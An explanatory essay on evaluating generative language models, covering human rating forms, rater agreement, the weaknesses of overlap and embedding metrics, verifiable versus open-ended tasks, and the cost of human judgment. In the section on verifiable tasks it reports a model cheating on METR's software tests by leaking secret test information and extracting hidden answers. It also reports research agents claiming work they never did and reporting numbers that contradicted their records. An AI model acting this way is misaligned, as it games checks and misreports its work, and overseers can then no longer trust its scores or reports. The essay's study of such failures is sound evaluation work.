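# Evaluating generative language models: why human rating becomes the bottleneck and how users' prompts stand in for real use

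## The two parts of an evaluation: judging answers and choosing prompts

A generative language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers also train these models to treat the prompt as an instruction, so a single program can translate a contract or suggest a birthday present.

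The difficulty of grading an answer depends on the task. If the prompt asks the model to label a guest's hotel review as positive or negative, the task is closed, which means that there is a correct label and a few lines of code can check the output against it. If the prompt asks for the hotel's reply to the guest, the task is open-ended, which means that many answers are acceptable. One good reply might apologise for the noise and offer a discount, while another might explain the building work next door and invite the guest to call. These replies could share almost no wording with each other or with what the manager would have written. A bad reply might be well written but promise a refund that the hotel does not give, and someone has to read it to catch the mistake.

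Research tests still mostly score answers by comparing them with a known correct one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests for language models) from leading conferences up to 2024. Although 46.4% asked for free responses at least in part, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, while 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used a model judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's output.

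### The score as an average

Behind most headline scores, for closed and open-ended tasks alike, lies the same quantity. Let m be the model, x a prompt and m(x) the model's answer. Let s be the scoring function, which turns a prompt and an answer into a number, say between 0 and 1. And let D be the prompt distribution: the kinds of prompts that occur in some setting and how often each occurs. The score of the model is then

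S(m) = E[ s(x, m(x)) ], with x ~ D

where E stands for the expected value, an average over all the prompts in D that counts common prompts more heavily than rare ones. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, defines the score of a model in essentially this way and shows that error rates and rates of made-up answers both fit the form. In Talwar's version s also takes in the correct label for x. An open-ended task has no such label, and a judge has to fill the gap.

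Nobody can run every prompt in D, so an evaluator runs n of them and averages the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger unseen population and estimates how far the sample average is likely to be from the population average. For pass/fail scores with average p, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If a model passes 70% of 100 prompts, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points; with 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.46. Part of this error comes from the model, whose answers vary from run to run, and evaluators can shrink that part by averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt. The rest comes from which prompts were sampled, and evaluators can reduce it only by running more prompts.

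All of this takes s and D to be the right ones. If either is wrong, a larger sample does not help.

Human rating comes in at s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If the true share of good answers is t, the judge will on average report 0.9t + 0.3(1 − t). A model with 50% good answers scores 60%, and a model with 90% scores 84%. The weaker model's score is too high and the stronger model's is too low, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, notes that when the judge is biased, more tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise".

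If a judge errs at the same rates on both models, the gap between their scores shrinks but the better model still scores higher. Schultzberg shows that unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose model A gives good answers 60% of the time and model B 55%, and the judge passes 30% of A's bad answers but 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes more smoothly. If the judge also fails 10% of each model's good answers, A scores 66% and B scores 72%. A hurried human rater who favors smooth prose can cause the same reversal as an automated judge.

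Users' prompts bear on the choice of which prompts to test. A model might give good answers to 90% of programming questions and 60% of requests for personal advice. On a prompt set that is four-fifths programming, it would score 84%. If its actual users ask for advice four-fifths of the time, it would give good answers to only 66% of their prompts, even if every judgment behind the 84% is correct.

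Talwar gives a more everyday example, a chatbot inside a transit agency's app. Riders will ask it how much a monthly pass costs, so the test has to include that question. Evaluators often discard test questions that a model may have seen in training, since a memorised answer is weak evidence of ability. Talwar argues that discarding this question would be counter-productive, because riders will keep asking it whether or not the model has seen it.

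Standard error bars don't account for a badly chosen D. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a test's fixed questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has wider error bars, so two models can differ clearly on the fixed test but not on the wider universe. However, "similar" means similar to the test's questions, so if users ask about other things, even the wider error bars describe the wrong population. This is a practical risk, because Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks and only 17.1% sampled any of their items at random, while 27.0% relied at least partly on whatever data was readily available.

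The average can also hide rare but serious harms. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers have tested text-generating systems, gives the example of a medical model whose output is good in 99.9% of cases and harmful in the remaining 0.1%. The model would be unacceptable despite its excellent S(m). An expected score is suitable for measuring typical usefulness, but finding rare harms requires other methods.

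### Forms of human judgment

Raters, the people who judge model outputs, mostly work in one of three ways. With a rating scale, the rater grades one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. With a rubric, the rater marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. For the hotel's reply, the criteria might include "apologises for the noise" and "promises no refund". The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also lists simple good/bad votes and the ranking of several texts at once, and Reiter reports a recent move towards having knowledgeable people mark the specific errors in a text.

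The choice changes what s is. A rating is itself a value of s. A rubric produces one by adding up the criteria met, often with heavier weights on the important ones. A pairwise comparison doesn't score a single answer. Averaging comparisons gives a win rate, which is meaningful only relative to the opponent. To place many models on one scale, statisticians have to fit a strength to each model so that the differences in strength account for the wins and losses.

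*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these forms, rubrics and pairwise comparison. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it how deep, precise and complete to be, so they knew the intended order in advance. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers, using the rubric on some tasks and pairwise comparison on others. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' verdicts on each task, the order from pairwise comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubrics (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). Single judgments were much noisier. The answer meant to be better won 66.9% of pairwise comparisons and 54.2% of the comparisons implied by rubric scores. The median pairwise judgment took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric took 4.73.

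The problem with the rubrics seems to be that individual criteria rarely separated two answers. When the researchers compared answers of different quality on each criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons with the length difference reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. The lawyers may have favoured length itself, or thorough legal work may take more words; the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The result therefore supports pairwise comparison over these particular rubrics for ranking answers, but it is weaker evidence that the lawyers were recognising quality. Unlike a preference alone, a rubric can also show which criterion an answer failed.

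All of these methods judge the text rather than the effects of using it. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for recording human evaluation experiments, calls an evaluation intrinsic if it assesses outputs without considering their effect on anything outside the system, and extrinsic if it assesses them by such an effect, for instance on how well a user performs a task.

People's ratings of a model's answers may not match the results of using those answers. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that drafts email replies, where how much people like the drafts may not match how much time the drafts save. They cite an older experiment with computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Schultzberg's running example is a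 customer-support agent. A judge can read each reply and decide whether it resolves the customer's ticket correctly under company policy. But the company wants to know whether the problem stays solved for seven days, with no hand-off to a human and no second contact, and the judge can't tell that from the reply alone.

### Agreement between raters

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so raters are usually checked against each other. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent raters give the same judgment. In its raw form, it is the percentage of items on which two raters match.

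Raw percentages flatter raters when one verdict dominates. Suppose two raters each read 100 replies and each accept 90 of them. They both accept the same 85 and both reject the same 5, and they split on the remaining 10, so they agree on 90%. But two people who accepted 90% of replies at random, without reading them, would also agree most of the time: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The statistic kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

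kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each rater had accepted only half the replies, expected agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

In a real example, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts pick the better of two long AI-written research reports for each of 5,651 pairs. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. With two options and neither favoured, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. This matches the paper's reported Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Correcting for chance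 also matters for model judges. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 of them, raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good from bad by tens of percentage points.

Elangovan and colleagues have reservations about relying on chance-corrected figures alone. The correction partly guards against guessing, but conscientious raters may not be guessing. If nearly every answer deserves a 4, a few disagreements over whether a rare bad answer is a 1 or a 2 can sharply lower the chance-corrected figure while barely changing the percentage agreement. They advise computing both and looking at the individual items.

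Neither figure shows that the raters are right. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. For example, two people who both prefer longer answers will agree closely, and their shared preference will affect s.

### The case for human raters and users' prompts

In May 2024, Elangovan and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs addressed both parts of the formula, s and D. On s, they argued that evaluators of generative models depend far more on people because the models produce natural language rather than a label, and free text is hard to score automatically. On D, they argued that evaluators should test the models on prompts that emulate what end users do with them, because the models follow instructions for an enormous variety of tasks.

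For the step about D, they observe that users ask for all kinds of things that benchmark designers did not plan for, and that users phrase the same request in many different ways. They also point out that older specialised models could outperform ChatGPT on traditional research tasks such as sentiment analysis. Ranking the models by those tasks alone would have produced an order that, they write, clearly does not match users' experience. They propose keeping the standard tasks and adding user scenarios to them.

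Much of this can be measured. Automatic scores tracked human judgment poorly when the methods were mostly counts of word overlap with a reference answer (an answer written or chosen in advance), and better methods could change that. Model judges are the obvious candidate. Reiter wrote in 2026 that they seem to work well in some cases and not in others, and that many researchers use them without checking. Elangovan and colleagues had already noticed a circularity in how researchers check them. Researchers validate a model judge by its correlation with human ratings, so the human ratings have to be sound first. Whether they are sound also has to be measured, which matters especially for a paper that spends many of its pages on how raters go wrong.

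The argument about D depends on users' prompts differing from research tasks enough to change scores or rankings. The sentiment example suggests that they do, but its claim about users' experience isn't backed by measurement. The argument also assumes that a prompt set can emulate real use. Reiter describes a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine* that casts some doubt on this. Models handled health scenarios well when researchers gave them the scenario directly or when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves in a confused way.

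No experiment can settle whose use the test prompts should represent. A hospital and a games studio could buy the same model and rightly test it on different prompts.

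## Why free text resists automatic scoring

Evaluators would not need raters if a program could supply s, the score for each answer. A program costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer the same score. For more than twenty years, the usual approach has been for a person to write a reference answer and a program to measure how closely the model's output resembles it.

### Counting shared words

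The two best-known measures, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU comes from machine translation. For n-grams of each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of those in the output that also occur in the reference. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from summarisation and originally calculated the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs.

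Suppose a patient asks about weekend hours and the reference answer is "The clinic is closed on Sunday". One model falsely answers "The clinic is open on Sunday". This shares five of the reference's six words and three of its five word pairs, so it scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and 0.60 on ROUGE-2. Another model answers "Nobody works there Sundays", which is true but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on both. Some versions of ROUGE reduce words to their stems first, so that "Sundays" matches "Sunday", but the true answer still matches only one of the reference's six words. ROUGE gives "closed" the same weight as "the", even though changing "closed" to "open" reverses the meaning.

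BLEU gives both answers 0 because neither contains a run of four words from the reference. Its inventors meant it for whole test sets, with counts pooled across many sentences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of two decades of criticism of such methods, cites a 2018 review by Reiter. He concluded that BLEU is useful as a diagnostic while developing translation systems, but not for other tasks or for judging single passages.

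Adding references seems the obvious repair. Suppose the clinic does open on Saturdays, and the evaluator adds a second correct reference, "The clinic is open on Saturday but closed on Sunday". BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of the references. The false answer now matches on all six words, all five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. Its score is

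(1 × 1 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

while "Nobody works there Sundays" stays at 0. The evaluator has added a true sentence and made the scoring worse.

A third reference worded like the true answer would have helped, but an evaluator can't write enough references. If the writer of the hotel's reply to a noise complaint makes only five decisions, such as which explanation to give and what to offer, and has four options for each, there are 4^5 = 1,024 different replies before any variation in wording. Ten references would cover less than 1% of them. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that comparison with references becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is. They also point out that ROUGE keeps the best match when there are several references, so an extra reference can raise the score of a bad answer as well as a good one, but never lower it.

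### Comparing vectors and whole collections

Embedding-based metrics try to compare the meanings of two texts rather than their exact words, so a paraphrase can earn credit without repeating any words. The best known, BERTScore (2020), uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its context. It then pairs each token in one text with the token in the other whose vector is closest in angle, and averages the similarities.

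The clinic example is still hard for this method. "Open" and "closed" appear in much the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors tend to be similar, and the other five words of the false answer match the reference almost perfectly. Gehrmann and colleagues describe two 2021 experiments that found this kind of weakness. Kaster and colleagues showed that embedding-based metrics remain sensitive to word overlap, and that sentences with similar words but different meanings can produce misleading scores. Sai and colleagues altered texts in 34 ways, such as by jumbling word order or changing numbers, and found that even metrics with good overall results were not entirely robust to such simple changes.

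Researchers have also trained metrics directly on human ratings. This has worked best in translation, where annual competitions have produced ratings for more than fifteen years. These metrics are forerunners of today's model judges, and both need human labels to begin with.

MAUVE (2021) measures whether a model's texts, as a collection, resemble a collection of human texts. It turns thousands of texts from each collection into vectors and sorts the vectors into clusters. It then compares how the human and model texts are spread over the clusters and gives a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more similar. The score falls if the model often writes things that people rarely write, or never writes some of the things that people do. This makes MAUVE useful for detecting a model that repeats itself or writes everything in one style.

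MAUVE cannot grade a single answer. It assigns each answer to a cluster, and the cluster doesn't show whether the answer is right. Suppose a hotel chain has a thousand good replies to a thousand guests and shuffles them so that each guest gets a reply meant for someone else. Almost every reply is now wrong, but the collection contains the same thousand texts. If the program compares the replies without the guests' messages, the MAUVE score doesn't change.

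### How well the metrics matched human judgment

Most measurements of how well automatic metrics match human judgment come from summarisation and predate today's chatbots. According to the survey by Gehrmann and colleagues, Kryscinski and colleagues (2019) collected five crowdworkers' judgments on each of 100 samples from a standard set of news articles. ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, did not significantly correlate with the workers' ratings of either the content or the language of machine-written summaries. Fabbri and colleagues (2021) added three expert judgments per item and tested more metrics. The correlations were similarly low, and embedding-based metrics did not significantly improve on word overlap. Gao and Wan (2022) found consistent results for dialogue summaries. Elangovan and colleagues (2024) cited that study and one other for their claim that automatic metrics track human judgment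 poorly.

Moramarco and colleagues (2022) found that, for notes on medical consultations, simply counting the edits needed to turn the output into the reference gave better results than ROUGE.

A sample of 100 is small, and failing to find a significant correlation does not prove there is none. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) reanalysed some of the summarisation data and reached the same conclusion about ROUGE, but warned that the confidence intervals were wide. Noise in the human ratings also weakens any measured correlation. Still, several teams got similar results with different raters and datasets, so a flaw in one study is unlikely to explain them all.

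A metric's correlation with human judgments also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. Almost any metric can tell gibberish from a decent summary, but developers usually want to compare two decent systems. Bhandari and colleagues (2020) found that metrics disagree when the summaries are close in quality. Deutsch and colleagues (2022) found that correlations with human preferences between systems were near zero, because the uncertainty in the metrics' scores was far larger than the differences between the systems. This problem gets worse as models improve and become closer in quality.

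Translation is the main exception, because the source text largely determines what a translation has to convey. Kocmi and colleagues (2021) found automatic metrics good enough to rank whole translation systems, and recommended a mix of word-overlap metrics and metrics built on language models.

None of this changed habits much at the time. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% of them reported no other automatic metric.

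### When the reference is wrong

All reference-based scores assume that the reference is a good answer. This assumption often fails in XSum, a widely used summarisation dataset that takes the opening sentence of each BBC news article as the reference summary of the rest. Journalists often put a first name, an age or a place in the opening sentence and never repeat it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people check reference summaries against the articles and found that over 75% contained content the article did not support.

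A summary can make a true claim that its source doesn't support. As Gehrmann and colleagues explain, Maynez and colleagues separated summaries that misrepresent the source, such as by turning a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor", from summaries that add information to it. Added information may well be true, and it usually is when a journalist adds it.

The additions distort the scores whether or not a model sticks to the article. If the reference gives a man's age and the article doesn't, a model that adds nothing can't match that part of the reference, while one that habitually invents ages will sometimes match it. Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in datasets where the task is to describe a table in words. BLEU and ROUGE gave higher scores to outputs that contained unsupported information similar to that in the references. Freitag and colleagues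 (2020) found a milder form in translation, where references written in the stiff style typical of translated text can keep good translations from scoring well, including those better written than the reference.

### What a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a maths problem with a numerical solution, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, as long as it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. A proof checker can verify that each step of a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Format constraints are easier to check, since a few lines of code can test whether a reply is under 100 words or contains a phone number.

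A task can have many acceptable answers and still be easy to score automatically. Thousands of different programs can pass the same unit tests, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if nobody had thought of its approach before. In both cases, a decisive test exists that doesn't compare the answer with a reference. Researchers call such tasks verifiable and contrast them with open-ended tasks, which lack such a test.

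Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe automatic verification as objective, repeatable and easy to scale, but limited to tasks where success can be measured by metrics chosen in advance. Code that passes its tests can still be unreadable or insecure. A proof checker can verify the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the theorem people care about.

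A model can also pass a check without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and chose to count them, so even the automatic score relied on human judgment.

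Such checks cover little of an open-ended task like the hotel's reply. A program could require that the reply include the guest's name, stay under 120 words and not contain the word "refund". It would pass "We will return the cost of your first night", which promises a refund, and fail "I'm afraid we cannot offer a refund", which follows the hotel's policy. The evaluator could ban more phrases and allow some exceptions, but a promise of a refund, like a good reply, can be worded in too many ways to list, so this approach has the same difficulty as references. A word list also can't detect a reply that is polite in every sentence but leaves the guest feeling brushed off.

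### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, evaluators can't run only the automatic checks and infer how well models do on open-ended tasks. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar split inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment.

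*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard explanation, which is that developers train models by rewarding them for correct results. This works best where a program can easily tell good outputs from bad ones. On this account, the lack of an automatic test makes free text harder to train for as well as hard to score.

Kapoor and colleagues base their case partly on experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave the research question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for computing. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, so they would probably have passed a test of whether the code ran. But the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall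 grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Among other faults, the agents had tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

The agents had AI reviewers criticise their drafts through dozens of revisions. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so a lack of feedback does not fully explain the problem.

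The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the marks were so low that this is unlikely to have changed the verdict. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found a similar result on a larger sample. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished follow-up to their own work and a rubric of the conditions that a good paper on it would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

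These results are good evidence of a gap but much weaker evidence that it is growing, which would take repeated measurements on both sides. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes closer to showing a trend by comparing estimates of how long a task (in human working time) models can complete with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. But Naam compares real work with projections, and real work differs from benchmark tasks in more ways than being hard to verify.

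The best evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from METR's November 2026 tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models were also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which METR researchers then judged. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models went in one year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", the level of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is more recent than the model whose papers Kirgis and colleagues had graded. The bar may be lower than it sounds, however, because the same article reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

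In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly at political science research. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention an analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research had doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeded a human expert baseline.

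So models are improving quickly on at least some open-ended tasks. It is harder to tell whether they are catching up with their performance on verifiable tasks, because there is no common unit for comparing progress on the two. On METR's original tasks, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months, but nobody can say how many doublings lie between "clearly below" and "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is the time grading takes. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took experts days.

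## What human judgments cost and how many are needed

The cost of having people rate a set of models is a product of six numbers:

cost = prompts × models × samples per prompt × raters per sample × hours per judgment × hourly pay

The number of judgments needed is the number of models times the number of prompts, samples (answers a model gives to the same prompt) and raters, so even modest values can require a lot of work. Ten models, 500 prompts, two samples per prompt and three raters per sample make 30,000 judgments. At two minutes each, they take 1,000 hours.

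The formula holds when raters judge each answer alone or against one fixed opponent. If they compare every model with every other, ten models form 45 pairs, so the evaluator pays for 45 sets of judgments instead of ten.

### GDPval, an expensive case

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the kind of work professionals do for pay. The OpenAI team chose 44 mostly digital occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors, from nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable the professional produced, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220.

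Raters scored models on the 220 tasks by reading each request and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, including one produced by a professional in the raters' own occupation. The raters may sometimes have guessed who produced a deliverable, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its name.

Each of the seven models did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three raters judged each result. This required 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model, and a comparison took over an hour on average. If raters made each comparison separately, evaluating one model would take about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a full-time working year. Raters presumably saved some of this time by ranking several deliverables at once, because they had to read the request and its files only once.

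Patwardhan and colleagues also timed each rater's first review of a task. These reviews took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation, or about $47 an hour. At that wage, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $94,000 if each took an hour, and about $170,000 if each took as long as a first review. Both figures are probably too low, because people with this much experience usually earn more than the median.

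Producing the deliverables cost far less. A professional's work on a task was worth $361 on average. GPT-5's cost was 474 times lower, about 76 cents per task, so its 660 deliverables cost about $500 in total.

Even at this price, the judgments were noisy. Two experts who rated the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. This measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. In a follow-up, other experts rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's, and 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

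The team also trained a model judge, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is close to 71%, but the judge could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It also agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and do not consider the judge a full substitute for it.

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) called GDPval a first version and said later versions would cover more occupations and more interactive work. The conference paper, *GDPval* (2026), still covers the original 44 occupations. OpenAI still uses the benchmark in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), which links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of OpenAI's models. But the launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list no GDPval score.

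The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks but replaces the human raters with a panel of models that compare the results, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It also runs each model once per task instead of three times. These changes eliminate expert pay and two-thirds of the model runs.

### How many judgments a score needs

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random, one rater compares two models' answers to each, and the win rate is close to 50%. The standard error is then 0.5/√n. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

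95% interval ≈ win rate ± 0.98/√n

With 100 judgments, the interval is about 10 points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points takes about 1,070 judgments, and to 1 point about 9,600. At GDPval's pace of an hour or more per comparison, 9,600 judgments would take five people working full-time most of a year.

A small sample of human judgments can leave it unclear how well a model judge agrees with experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the GDPval tasks to estimate how much economic value models produce per unit of energy, with a model judge in place of the experts. The judge's decisions matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 87%. The judge might therefore do little better than chance, or it might agree with experts more often than GDPval's experts agreed with each other.

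Comparing two separate scores takes more judgments than measuring one to the same accuracy, because both scores contain error. If two models' scores are each accurate to within 3 points, the difference between the scores is accurate only to within about 4.2. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces this error, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

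### More prompts or more raters

An evaluator who can afford 660 judgments could have three raters judge 220 prompts each, or one rater judge each of 660 prompts. With n prompts and k raters per prompt, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

V_prompt/n + V_rater/(nk)

V_prompt measures how much the score would vary from prompt to prompt if very many raters judged each answer. V_rater measures how much raters differ on the same answer. Adding raters shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

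GDPval's agreement figure gives a rough idea of the sizes. Ignore ties and assume a win rate of 50%, so that a single verdict has a variance of 0.25. If a share q of all possible raters would prefer the model's answer, two of them disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of their verdicts. Disagreement of 29% therefore means that V_rater is about 0.145, which leaves 0.105 for V_prompt. The formula then gives these intervals:

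| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Judgments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | ±6.6 points |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | ±5.2 points |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | ±3.8 points |
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | ±4.6 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |

With 220 prompts, even an unlimited number of raters would leave an interval of ±4.3 points. In each case, spreading the same number of judgments over more prompts gives a narrower interval.

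GDPval's design falls between rows of the table, because its nine judgments per task covered three different answers. On the same assumptions, its interval is between 3.0 and 4.6 points, depending on how much of V_prompt comes from the tasks rather than from variation between the model's attempts. OpenAI had another 1,100 tasks ready. If it had spread the 1,980 judgments over all 1,320 tasks, with one answer per task and one or two raters for each, the interval would have been about 2.5 points. However, outsiders can inspect the 220 public tasks and rerun the test on them.

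All this assumes that a new prompt costs nothing. If prompts are expensive, the best number of raters per prompt for a fixed budget is

k = √[(V_rater/V_prompt) × (cost of a prompt/cost of a judgment)]

A new GDPval task costs at least $361, the cost of the professional work that goes into its deliverable, while a judgment costs $47 to $86. These prices give a k of two or three raters per prompt if the task will test only one model, and about one if seven models share the cost of the task. With only one rater per prompt, the evaluator can't measure agreement between raters, so it makes sense to have a second rater judge a random part of the set.

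The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. This fails when a few people do all the rating and each has a consistent habit, such as favouring longer answers. Suppose each rater's habit typically shifts the win rate by 5 points, up for some raters and down for others. With three raters, the shifts only partly cancel, leaving an error of ±5.7 points whether the raters judge 200 prompts or 20,000. With 30 raters, the error falls to ±1.8 points. The evaluator should therefore spend money on more raters before more prompts.

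If the whole pool of raters has the same habit, hiring more people from that pool doesn't help either.

### Pay and time per judgment

GDPval is near the top of the price range, and *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* is near the bottom. For the latter, Popp, Keck and colleagues paid participants €12 an hour to judge eight short answers from a simulated workplace assistant on criteria such as correctness and readability. Participants who rated each answer on its own took 26 minutes on average. Those who compared every answer with every other took 61 minutes, because eight answers make 28 pairs.

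At the other extreme, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label model outputs, with some tasks taking several hours.

| Raters | What they judged | Time per judgment | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (Popp and colleagues) | One short answer | 3.3 minutes | €12 |
| Participants (Popp and colleagues) | A pair of short answers | 2.2 minutes | €12 |
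| Professionals (Patwardhan and colleagues) | A work deliverable, first review | 109 minutes | about $47 (median wages) |
| Oncologists (Unell and colleagues) | Clinical text | up to several hours | up to $500 |

Judging a pair of short answers cost Popp and colleagues about 44 cents, while a GDPval review cost $86. The GDPval rater earned about four times as much per hour, but most of the gap comes from time, because the review took about 50 times as long. Specialists don't always take longer, though. The practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of under two minutes to choose between two legal answers, less time than the participants in the workplace study spent on each pair.

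The form of judgment can matter as much as the rate of pay. Popp and colleagues estimated how many participants each method would need to detect differences between four models, and multiplied by the time and pay:

| Method | Participants needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each answer on a scale | 32 | €169 |
| Picking the best and worst of four | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no on each criterion | 382 | €2,492 |
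| Comparing every pair | 299 | €3,673 |

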